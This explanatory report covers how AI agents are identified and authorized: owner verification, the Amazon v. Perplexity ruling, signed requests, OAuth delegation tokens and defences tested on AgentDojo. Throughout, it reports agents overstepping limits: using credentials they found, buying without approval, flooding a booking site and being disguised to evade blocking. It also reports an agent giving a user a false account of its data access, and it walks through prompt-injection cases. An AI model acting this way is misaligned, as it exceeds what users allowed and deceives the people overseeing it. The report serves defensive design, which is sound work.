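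In reconstructions of nine cases from the study, the full design blocked all nine. A version that checked the details of each action but did not verify the user blocked four, and the five it missed all involved somebody passing as the owner. Kodathala built the system he was testing and rewrote the simpler version himself, so an independent test would be useful. The result also assumes that users' keys stay secret. An operator should not keep such a key where the agent can read it, since agents at Anthropic have searched files and memory for credentials.

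He also ran the gateway on a set of simulated banking tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. It used a list of approved payees to block all seven actions that the models attempted on the attacker's behalf. Verifying the user didn't help, because the models were acting for the genuine user. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

Narrow permissions can limit what a planted instruction makes an agent do, but the owner has to decide in advance what each task needs. If Chris allowed Ash to reply only to people who had written to him, Ash could not forward his mail to an unknown address. It also could not email a new supplier until he gave it permission.

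### Agents posing as users or colleagues

An agent can also mistake another agent's instructions for its owner's. An advisory in GitLab's vulnerability database describes how this could happen in OpenClaw. When one session sent a message to another, OpenClaw stored it under the same label as the user's messages and didn't record where it came from. An agent reading that history could treat the message as an instruction from its owner, without anyone having forged the owner's name.

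OpenClaw's developers also limited the settings that an agent can change. According to an advisory from OSV (2026), a database of software vulnerabilities, only the owner could reach the function that changes settings, but OpenClaw does not treat the model as a trusted principal. An agent working for its real owner might still be misled into changing the settings, so the software now rejects all but a short list of changes. This restriction would not necessarily have protected the memory files that Ash rewrote.

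An agent may also present itself as a colleague to other agents, which may not know who controls it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports that about 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook belonged to 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. An account could belong to a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a script or a person. An agent that asked ten others for advice might get all ten answers from the same operator.

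Agents could address some of these problems by signing their messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to give an agent a verifiable identity, including tokens signed by a trusted provider and certificates issued within an organisation. A signature on a message lets the recipient prove who sent it. If Ash had required a signature from Chris, the researcher could not have used a display name instead. Signatures could also distinguish another agent's request from the user's, if the software stores the sender's identity with the message.

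A valid signature doesn't show that the sender is entitled to make the request or has good reasons for it. Influenced by the planted constitution, Ash sent Flux emails meant to make Flux shut down. The emails came from Ash, so a signature would have made them more convincing. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, accounts for this by always treating the sending agent as untrusted. A separate service records the agent's session and signs its messages, and the recipient still has to decide whether to act on them.

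The signature also doesn't show what is using the identity or who is responsible for it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity. Even when the identity is linked to a verified person, that person may have been paid or coerced to register the agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) calls such a link "cryptographically genuine and socially fraudulent".

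An agent can also misread an accurate identifier. During a conversation with Ash on Discord, Flux saw messages it had written earlier under its own user ID and concluded that a second copy of Flux was taking part. It began posting its source code in public so that the two could compare. Ash worked out what was happening but did not intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to realise its mistake.

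## Agents that log in as their users

In the *Agents of Chaos* study, people posed as an agent's owner, whereas many commercial agents are built to present themselves to websites as their owners. A browsing or shopping agent typically works inside its user's session, the period after a login when a website treats every request from that browser as coming from the account holder. The user has agreed to this, at least for the task at hand, but the website's logs show only the user.

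At login, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The cookie works as a bearer token, so when an agent clicks a button in the same browser, the website receives the same cookie as if the user had clicked. The browser also sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, but the software's developer can put any name there.

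The session also gives the agent more power than most tasks need. South points out that agents bypass the authorization controls in companies' APIs (the interfaces they provide for other programs) when they operate web pages visually. A shop's API could let a program read past orders but not place new ones, whereas an agent in the user's session can press any button the user can.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

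Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent of this kind in November 2025. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional feature of Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which runs on the user's computer. Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes how the Assistant works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, his opinion for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer makes all the requests to Amazon.

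Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string. Doing so would have let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant. If it did, that would be worse than leaving out a label, because Perplexity would have disguised the agent to get past a refusal.

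Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity obtained information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

Amazon was in effect claiming a right to know who is accessing its platform and to refuse them access. A precedent for this was Facebook's 2016 win against Power Ventures, a company whose software acted inside users' Facebook accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have shared their credentials with it, and that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized. Amazon also argued that a court should attribute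 the Assistant's steps to Perplexity, because the Assistant decides them under direction from Perplexity's servers.

Perplexity replied that its own computers had never accessed Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without making Apple the shopper. On this view, the Assistant has no intentions apart from its user's, and the user may choose any tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

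Both companies have a commercial interest in the principle they defend. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and Perplexity, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, accused it of wanting to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Perplexity has a product that works on Amazon only if Amazon can't refuse it. A shop that can recognise agents can use that ability to protect its customers or its advertising revenue, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which it is doing.

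### What the courts have decided

On 9 March 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the order required Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August.

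The appeals court's reasoning depended on the meaning of "access". The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the court regarded the Assistant as a tool. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers with the tool's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, count as entry. For this, the court drew on a technical description in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* by McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), filed in support of Perplexity on behalf of several organisations, including the maker of the Firefox browser.

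The Power Ventures precedent did not help Amazon, because the court in that case had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. The judges also noted that the act is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities against liability. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution.

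The court decided the case on access and didn't rule on authorization, where Amazon's warnings and Perplexity's silence about the Assistant would have mattered most. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that an agent may conceal what it is. Smith also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as a tort claim (a civil claim for harm), and whether the answer would change if Perplexity exercised more control over the Assistant.

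That last reservation could matter for agents that run on their makers' machines. Comet's requests to Amazon come from the user's own computer. If a company runs the browser in its own data centre, its computers contact the shop directly, so the company could not rely on the same facts. It might still argue that the user is the one accessing the site, but the Ninth Circuit has not said whether that would be enough.

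Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling sent the case back to the trial court, and so far the judges have assessed only whether Amazon is likely to win, based on an early record.

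### When the website can punish only the user

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept. But if an agent looks like its user, a site can enforce its terms against the agent only by acting against the user's account. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

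Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent* recounts, partly from a CNN report, what a venture investor discovered in September after asking an agent called Instinct to get him a table at a New York restaurant where reservations are hard to get. The agent contacted Resy hundreds of times an hour, day and night. He learned of this only when he tried to log in and found that Resy had deactivated his account. Resy later restored it.

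Closing the investor's account stopped the requests made in his name, but it didn't change how the agent acted for other customers. It also punished someone who had asked for a dinner reservation and probably didn't know how often the agent was checking for one. If Resy had been able to tell the agent from the investor, it could have slowed the agent down and let him keep his account.

### A login code in an inbox the agent can read

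Instinct is an agent from Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco start-up. People text it requests, which it carries out on a cloud computer with a browser, the user's connected accounts and stored credentials. If those accounts include the user's email, an agent like this can also read the one-time login codes that websites send there.

Many websites email the user a code after she enters her password. The code shows only that whoever enters it can read her inbox, just as the password shows only that they have the password. Treating the code as evidence that she is present therefore relies on nobody else reading her email. An agent with her password and access to her inbox can pass both checks while she is asleep, and the website receives no sign that she is absent.

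The two checks are also supposed to fail separately, so a thief who buys a stolen password normally has to break into the inbox as well. If an agent's cloud computer holds the password and an open connection to the inbox, a thief who breaks into that computer gets both. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, warns in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that the inbox alone can be enough, because an agent with access to it can reset other passwords.

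According to Fingerprint, Instinct asks the user for the code by text message and then types it in. This is better than taking the code from her inbox, because she learns about the login and can refuse it. However, she is approving only the login. The code gives the website no evidence that she has agreed to anything the agent does in the following hour, such as changing a delivery address or cancelling an order.

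If an agent logs in as its user and then gives a false account of what it did, the login is harder to investigate. The website's log shows a correct password and a correct code, which would ordinarily be good evidence against a user who denied having logged in. If the agent also gives her a wrong explanation, she can't learn what happened from either source. Muse, Meta's personal agent, has reportedly given a user a wrong explanation, although not about a login. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* describes a journalist who asked Muse how it knew about his private messages. Muse said it had picked up the information from notifications, but he found that the software had been copying his message database to Meta's servers. This is only one user's account, but he checked the explanation against the files on his device instead of asking the agent again.

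To show that the user approved, a confirmation has to go through something the agent can't operate, such as a fingerprint prompt on the user's phone. It should also state what the user is approving, including the item and the price. And the software has to ask for it however the agent carries out the action. Annica Benning, an Instinct user quoted in Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, says the agent sends her a link to approve anything it buys with a credit card. She says it sent her one for a bikini and bought the bikini even though she never approved it. She believes it could do so because she had store credit, which didn't trigger the approval step that a card payment would have.

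### Fake agents and disguised agents

Websites that try to recognise agents by name can mistake other bots for AI agents, and AI agents for humans. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports figures for both errors, which Cequence, a vendor of protection against automated traffic, published in November 2026.

During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. All went to the sign-in page and produced errors. Cequence attributes them to attackers testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week. If the marketplace had allowed all traffic under that name because customers like the agent, it would have let the attack through.

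In the opposite case, a large telecoms company's sites began to receive a new kind of automated traffic in September, one day after a big consumer platform released a personal agent. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed the additional login checks, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

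A browser update revealed the automated traffic. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the share of this traffic using it went from almost nothing to around 98 per cent in about 48 hours, which suggests that one operator was updating a fleet of browsers in the cloud. Cequence classed more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the telecoms company let the traffic continue under monitoring.

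Cequence names neither the agents nor the companies, so outsiders can't check the figures, and it benefits when its customers worry about both problems. The browser-update evidence is still persuasive, because it is hard to think of another reason why thousands of separate customers would update within two days. The figures also give little support for blocking all agents. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, 85 per cent involved only reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven, or roughly 40,000, went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account, where it would matter who had sent the agent.

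Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do. A visitor that requests only the sign-in page and fails every time is an attacker, whatever name it gives. This method works well for attacks so unlike shopping, but it is much less useful for detecting an agent that shops normally in someone's account, because the agent's behaviour will resemble that person's. Fingerprint, another vendor, offers to recognise Instinct for its customers, but the match in its own example has only "medium" confidence.

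### How an agent's service can sign its requests

A service can instead prove that it sent a request. One method for this is Web Bot Auth, developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The method builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request.

The service first generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret, and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard address on its web domain. Anyone can fetch that directory over an encrypted connection, which ties the key to whoever controls the domain.

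Before the agent sends a request, its software assembles a short text *b*. This includes the name of the website it is contacting, the times at which the signature was made and will expire, an identifier for the key, and a label stating that the signature is for Web Bot Auth. It can also include the address of the directory and a nonce, the single-use random value that also appeared in Kodathala's gateway. The software then computes a signature σ from this text and the private key:

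σ = Sign(private key, *b*)

It attaches σ to the request, along with a list of what the signature covers and, usually, the address of the directory. The website fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has already stored, and rebuilds *b* from the request it actually received. It then checks that

Verify(public key, *b*, σ) = true

and that the signature has not expired. If someone has changed a signed part of the request, the rebuilt text will differ and the check will fail. Because *b* names the website, a shop that receives a signed request can't pass it on to a bank and pose as the agent there.

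The protection covers only what the service signs. If *b* leaves out the contents of an order, somebody who copied the signature could attach it to a different order at the same shop until it expired. Encrypted connections make the signature hard to copy, and a website can use the nonce to reject a signature it has seen before. The service can also sign a digest of the contents, though this takes both sides some extra work.

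A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the service's private key. If the real service had signed all its traffic, the marketplace could have blocked the 414,210 false visits without studying anybody's behaviour, by rejecting every request that used the service's name but lacked a valid signature.

But the signature doesn't show that the user consented. South treats authenticating the agent's software and establishing what the user has delegated to it as separate tasks, and Web Bot Auth addresses only the first. If Instinct had signed every request it made to the shop, the shop would have known that Instinct was buying the bikini. The signature would have been just as valid if Benning hadn't approved the purchase, or if a prompt injection had caused it. The agent would also normally still be working in its user's session, with all of the user's permissions.

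A signature also doesn't show that the service is reputable. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there, so a website needs some way to decide which domains to trust. If most websites accepted only a short list of large companies, a small developer with an honest agent would have trouble getting access.

Signing is easiest for agents that run in the cloud, where the service can keep its private key on its own machines. It is harder for Comet, because if Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of the browser, somebody would extract it and sign whatever they liked as Comet. Perplexity could instead sign on its servers, which the Assistant contacts anyway, or give each copy its own key. The software would still have to sign the Assistant's clicks and leave the user's unsigned, although both come from the same browser, and Amazon would have to trust it to tell them apart.

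The larger difficulty is that a service may not want websites to recognise its agent. Fingerprint says that Instinct does not sign its traffic with Web Bot Auth and uses websites as though it were a person. A website can't treat every unsigned request as an agent's, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. As long as shops block agents that identify themselves, the makers of agents have a good reason not to sign their traffic. Amazon has banned Muse from shopping on its site, according to TechRadar, and other companies have probably noticed. Signing will probably spread only if websites offer something in return, such as fewer bot checks or a promise to limit a misbehaving agent without closing its user's account.

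### Giving the agent its own session

*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes that websites let agents log in as themselves, with fewer permissions than their users have. Kim and Kim built a prototype of such a website and connected it to an authorization service called Auth, which issues short-lived keys.

Suppose Alice wants an agent to do something on the website. She first uses the website to set what each of her agents may access. She then asks Auth for a session key and states how much she trusts the agent. Auth creates the key but gives Alice only its identification number, which she passes to the agent. The agent presents the number to Auth, which checks that the agent belongs to the right group and releases the key only once.

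To log in, the agent has to prove that it holds the key without sending it. The website displays a random 32-digit nonce, and the agent returns

code = HMAC(session key, nonce)

together with the key's number. The website gets the same key from Auth, computes the code for itself and compares the two. From then on, the website checks each request against Alice's settings and refuses anything outside them.

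The time limits depend on how much the agent is trusted. In Kim and Kim's example, a highly trusted agent has a day to use its key and must authenticate again two hours after its first access. An agent with low trust has six hours to use its key and must authenticate again after five minutes. A short session reduces the damage from a stolen key, but five minutes may not be enough for a task such as comparing many sofas.

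| | Agent in its user's session | Signed requests in its user's session | Agent's own session |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the website can establish | Someone is logged in to the account | Which service signed the request | That a user arranged access for this kind of agent |
| What the agent may do | Anything the user may do | Anything the user may do, unless the website restricts that service | What the user has allowed, for a limited time |
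| What the website can shut off | The user's session or account | The service's access | The agent's session |

This would have helped in several of the cases above. Resy could have ended the agent's session and left the investor's account alone. If the shop had offered buying as a separate permission, Benning could have let her agent look for swimsuits without letting it pay for one, whether by card or with store credit. The shop would enforce that limit, so the limit would hold even if the agent misunderstood her or someone misled it.

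The design is weak at the step where the agent collects its key. As Kim and Kim describe it, Auth checks which group the agent belongs to, and that group could include other people's agents. Another agent in the group could apparently claim the key if it learned the key's number and presented it first. To prevent this, either Alice would have to keep the number private or Auth would have to record which agent the key was for.

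Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Kim and Kim found in an earlier case study that shopping sites have no standard way for users to delegate purchases to an agent. They mention Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets agents make payments for their users but works only within Mastercard's own system. A shop that doesn't want agents has no reason to build a separate way for them to access its site. Other designs would achieve a similar result with access tokens that name both the user and the agent. These designs would at least build on login systems that many websites already run.

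Users would also have to stop giving agents their passwords. If Alice gives her agent a restricted session but leaves her password in its files, the agent can log in as her whenever the restrictions block it, and the website would treat it as Alice. The agents at Anthropic did this with credentials they came across.

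## Tokens that name both the user and the agent

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind requests such as "Allow this app to see your calendar?" With some additions, it can issue a credential that names both the agent and the person it works for, so the agent doesn't have to use that person's login.

### Letting an app in without a password

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of problem that OAuth solves. A traveller wants an online calendar to read her itinerary from an airline. She could give the calendar her airline password, but then it could also cancel her flights.

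With OAuth, the calendar sends her to an authorization server whose tokens the airline accepts. She logs in there, sees what access the calendar is requesting, and agrees. The server then gives the calendar an access token that lets it read the itinerary and nothing else. The calendar never receives her password, and cancelling the token doesn't affect her account. The token also works while she is offline, which matters for an agent on a long task.

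An agent can use OAuth just as the calendar does. In the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, South judges that this works well when an agent uses several tools inside one company with its user present. It may fall short when the agent deals with other companies, keeps working long after its user has left, or passes work to other agents. An ordinary token may identify the app as well as the user, but thousands of people may use the same app, so the token does little to identify which agent acted or who put it to work.

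### One trip, two agents

Suppose Alice has an account with the online travel service her employer uses. She asks an agent, trip-agent, to arrange a trip to Lisbon, and trip-agent asks another agent, hotel-agent, to find a room. Each agent needs a token for the travel service.

Agents can get these tokens through token exchange, the standard in which Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. A program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person it is working for, and can add an actor token, which represents whoever will do the work. The server checks what it receives and issues a new token. If the program sent only a subject token, the new token identifies only the user. If it sent both, the server can also name the agent in the new token's "act" (actor) field.

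| Field | trip-agent's token | hotel-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| sub (whose authority it is) | alice | alice |
| act (who is using it) | trip-agent | hotel-agent, with trip-agent nested inside |
| scope (what it permits) | book flights, book hotels, read calendar, email hotels | book hotels, email hotels |
| exp (when it expires) | 18:00 | 15:00 |

In raw form, the "act" field of hotel-agent's token is

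{"sub": "hotel-agent", "act": {"sub": "trip-agent"}}

The outer name is the current agent's, and the inner name is the previous agent's. A third agent would add another layer. An authorization server normally signs its tokens, so hotel-agent could not remove trip-agent's name without invalidating the signature. An impersonation token for hotel-agent would have the same fields but no "act".

Trip-agent should itself request the token that hotel-agent will use. If it handed over its own token for hotel-agent to exchange, hotel-agent could keep a copy and use it to book flights. The standard also has an optional "may_act" field that names the party eligible to act for the token's subject. If Alice's original token names only trip-agent in that field, the server can refuse to let any other agent exchange it.

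### The same booking in three logs

Suppose hotel-agent books a room in the wrong city at 14:05. What the travel service's log shows depends on the credential that hotel-agent used:

| Credential | Log line |
|---|---|
| Alice's password | 14:05 user=alice action=book_hotel |
| Impersonation token | 14:05 sub=alice scope="book_hotels email_hotels" action=book_hotel |
| Delegation token | 14:05 sub=alice actor=hotel-agent via=trip-agent action=book_hotel |

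Given only the password entry, Alice, either agent, or a thief could have made the booking. The impersonation entry shows that whoever acted had a restricted token, which makes it less likely that Alice made the booking herself, but it doesn't identify anyone else. The authorization server may have recorded who requested the token, but the standard doesn't require this. It states only that some members of the identity system might be aware of the impersonation.

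The travel service can see from the delegation entry that hotel-agent made the booking and that trip-agent delegated the task to it. It can block hotel-agent without affecting Alice's account or trip-agent's access, which Resy could not do when an agent flooded it with requests in an investor's name. To hold someone responsible, the service would still have to find out who operates hotel-agent. Whether it can depends on who issued the agent's identity and what the issuer checked.

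Even a full chain of names may not explain a mistake. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a record of delegation must also include what each party authorized and under what conditions. The "act" field can't do this, because the standard limits it to information about identity. If Alice told trip-agent to stay under €150 a night and trip-agent passed on a limit of €300, hotel-agent's token would not show which agent changed the limit. An investigator would need a record of every grant in the chain.

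### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent acting for Alice should be able to do only what she may do herself and has also allowed the agent to do. In set notation, let P be Alice's own permissions and G₁ the permissions she grants to trip-agent. Trip-agent's effective permissions are the overlap:

E₁ = P ∩ G₁

When trip-agent passes permissions G₂ to hotel-agent, the same rule applies again, and it continues to apply however long the chain becomes:

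E₂ = E₁ ∩ G₂

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ ∩ Gₙ, and therefore Eₙ ⊆ Eₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ P

Suppose the sets are as follows:

- P = {book flights, book hotels, read calendar, email hotels, change payment card}
- G₁ = {book flights, book hotels, read calendar, email hotels, approve overspending}
- E₁ = {book flights, book hotels, read calendar, email hotels}
- G₂ = {book hotels, email hotels, change payment card}
- E₂ = {book hotels, email hotels}

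Alice tried to let trip-agent approve overspending, but only her manager may do that, so E₁ excludes that permission. Trip-agent then tried to let hotel-agent change Alice's payment card. Alice may change the card, but she never gave trip-agent that permission, so trip-agent can't pass it on. If hotel-agent asks to change the card, whether by mistake or because someone has planted an instruction on a hotel's web page, the travel service refuses. It also refuses if hotel-agent tries to book a flight, although both Alice and trip-agent could book one.

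*Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this scoped delegation and lists another kind with a maximum chain length. *AgentCap* (2026) turns both ideas into a test on numbers. A token passed from one agent to another must be for the same action and resource as its parent, and must satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

where b is the number of calls the token allows, e is its expiry time, d is how many more times an agent may pass it on, and the primes mark the new token. Since d falls at every step, the chain has to end.

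These inequalities compare each new token only with its parent, so an agent allowed 20 calls could still give 20 to each of three helpers. The service therefore also needs a running total for the whole task. In *AgentCap*, a gateway checks the remaining budget before each action, and whether anyone has revoked the token. A signature can't show either, because both can change after the server signs.

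The token-exchange standard recommends limiting scope but doesn't impose the subset rule, leaving the choice of scope to the authorization server. It also has services base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". The travel service must therefore trust the server to have narrowed hotel-agent's permissions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes the same criticism, that recording a chain of delegation doesn't reduce the authority passed along it. The paper's system computes the overlap outside the model at every step. It gave the expected answer in all 99 of the paper's test scenarios, which used chains of two to eight steps and included 76 scenarios where it was supposed to refuse.

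South describes two ways to narrow a token. Trip-agent can ask the authorization server for a narrower one, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Trip-agent can also add restrictions to its own token without contacting anyone, using formats called Macaroons and Biscuits. This suits loose networks of agents, but tokens that the issuer has never seen are harder to withdraw.

Withdrawing a token can also fail to disable a new one obtained through token exchange, because the standard creates no lasting link between the two. If Alice cancels trip-agent's token at 14:10, hotel-agent's token may keep working until 15:00. The travel service could prevent this by checking with the authorization server on each request, provided the server has recorded that hotel-agent's token came from trip-agent's.

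### Adapting OAuth to agents

South's white paper cites *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), which proposes naming the agent in the first token by changing the step in which the user gives consent. The app would name the agent in a "requested_actor" field, so that the authorization server could ask Alice to approve trip-agent specifically. After she agreed, trip-agent would prove its identity with an actor token before the server issued an access token. The log would then list Alice and her agent separately, starting with the first request.

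The proposal was an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft that never became a standard. Its last revision was on 25 August 2025, and it expired on 26 February 2026. According to the notice in an earlier version, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), such drafts last at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress". *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), another proposal for agents, expired in April 2026. Expiry may mean only that nobody submitted a new version, but a company that had built its product on either draft would be relying on an unmaintained document.

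Later drafts mostly try to combine existing parts. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), submitted in March, applies OAuth and existing standards for identifying software to agents, without defining a new protocol. In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, add evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps. That draft expires on 7 January 2027. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), which expires on 3 March 2027, uses token exchange to narrow permissions and adds no new token fields. These are all proposals, whereas the "act" field is part of a published standard that developers can already use.

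South and colleagues' earlier design goes further than the "act" field by giving Alice a signature of her own. It uses three tokens:

- an ID token about Alice, of the kind that ordinary logins already use
- an agent-ID token, which identifies trip-agent and can describe its capabilities and limits
- a delegation token, which Alice signs and which refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes

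With token exchange, the travel service has a statement from the authorization server that trip-agent is acting for Alice. With the delegation token, it also has her signature on the permissions she granted. The signature is better evidence if she later denies having agreed, provided the agent can't use her signing key.

The description of the agent can help even when nobody is dishonest. South and colleagues imagine an agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal as a physician. The portal gives it all the patient's records, including a video, but the agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on part of the evidence. It adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received a description of the agent that listed this limitation, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

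Alice would probably state her limits in everyday language, but a phrase such as "nothing too expensive" is too vague for software to enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate her instructions into exact rules, such as a maximum price per night. Alice would review the rules, and ordinary software would then enforce them. They leave testing the translation to future work. They also warn that people who see too many permission requests start approving them without reading, so Alice's review may not catch a mistranslation.

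### Tokens that only their owner can use

If hotel-agent's token is a bearer token, anyone who copies it can use it until 15:00, and the log will attribute their actions to hotel-agent. That false entry could mislead an investigator more than one that named only Alice, because it looks so specific.

Developers can prevent this by tying the token to a cryptographic key. As under Web Bot Auth, hotel-agent signs each request with a private key. Here, though, the authorization server has put a hash of the matching public key in the token. Hotel-agent sends the public key with each request, and the travel service verifies the signature and checks that

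H(public key) = the hash in the token

In this method, called DPoP, a thief with only the token can't produce the signature. A related method, mutual TLS, ties the token to a certificate that the agent uses when it opens an encrypted connection. South reports that the OpenID Foundation's security profile for high-risk services such as banking requires tokens bound by one of these methods. Kumar's draft would require bound tokens for agents.

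Binding the token to a key would have helped in one of Anthropic's office cases, where an agent found a colleague's misplaced GitHub token and opened a pull request with it. If GitHub had required a matching key, the agent would have needed to find that too. The key must be stored where the agent can't read it, such as in a separate security chip, because an agent that finds a token will probably also find a key in a file next to it.

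The authorization server also needs to verify who is requesting an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. Binding can't help when an agent misuses its own token, because both checks succeed.

### Services that ignore the agent's name

The travel service may check the signature and scope of hotel-agent's token, accept it, and then log only "alice", because its developers wrote the software before agents had tokens. The token shows that Alice delegated to hotel-agent, but the log entry is the same as if hotel-agent had impersonated her.

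McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, attributes part of the problem to the standards, which don't define a consistent way to represent an actor across the common kinds of token, or a way for a service to signal that it supports the actor field. As a result, he finds, systems represent actors differently. His draft would fill this gap, but its first version was due to expire around the start of November 2026. Until a format is agreed, anyone deploying an agent should make a test request and check the resulting log entry.

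The agent's name can also disappear further along, for example when the travel service passes the booking to a hotel chain whose older system accepts only an API key. South recommends a gateway that checks the agent's token and then substitutes the key that the older system expects. This is practical, but the hotel chain receives only the travel service's key. That key may permit much more than hotel-agent is allowed to do, so the gateway has to enforce the agent's limits. It should also log the agent's name with a booking number that appears in both companies' records, so that someone can match them later.

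The hotel chain may want to verify the series of agents for itself instead of relying on the travel service. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify several steps. Companies can agree on a private arrangement, but that helps little when an agent finds a new supplier while it is working.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

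Trip-agent is allowed to read Alice's calendar and email hotels. Suppose a fraudulent hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to send a copy of the calendar with any enquiry. Trip-agent can obey it using only its own permissions, and each request passes the subset rule. Removing its permission to send email wouldn't prevent this, because it could still pass the calendar text to hotel-agent, which is allowed to email hotels.

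Muruaga's system deals with this by keeping a history of the whole session. It holds a list X of pairs of action types that must not occur together, such as reading private data and sending a message outside the company. Once any agent in the session has performed one action of a pair, the system refuses the other. Permissions shrink as agents pass them on, but prohibitions accumulate, so hotel-agent would be subject to

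X₂ = X₁ ∪ (any further prohibitions for hotel-agent)

An attacker might split the theft into steps that no prohibited pair of actions covers, such as reading a file, copying it into a shared document and then sending that document internally. The system can therefore also prohibit ordered sequences of three or more actions.

To test this, Muruaga used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. His software inserted the attacker's chosen action after the agent's first legitimate one, as if an attacker controlled the model, so the test didn't depend on the model falling for an attack. He measured task completion separately, with a stronger model.

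| Tasks | Successful data or money theft, without and with the system | User's task completed, without the system | With the system, approvals refused | With the system, approvals granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 90% → 0% | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 75% → 0% | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 90% → 0% | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Messaging | 100% → 0% | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

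The last two columns differ in how the test treated actions that needed a person's approval. Averaged across all tasks, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the test blocked those actions and by 8.6 points when it simulated a person approving them. Completion of travel tasks barely fell, so a system like this might suit Alice well. An office would probably look for exemptions if it lost a tenth of its completed work.

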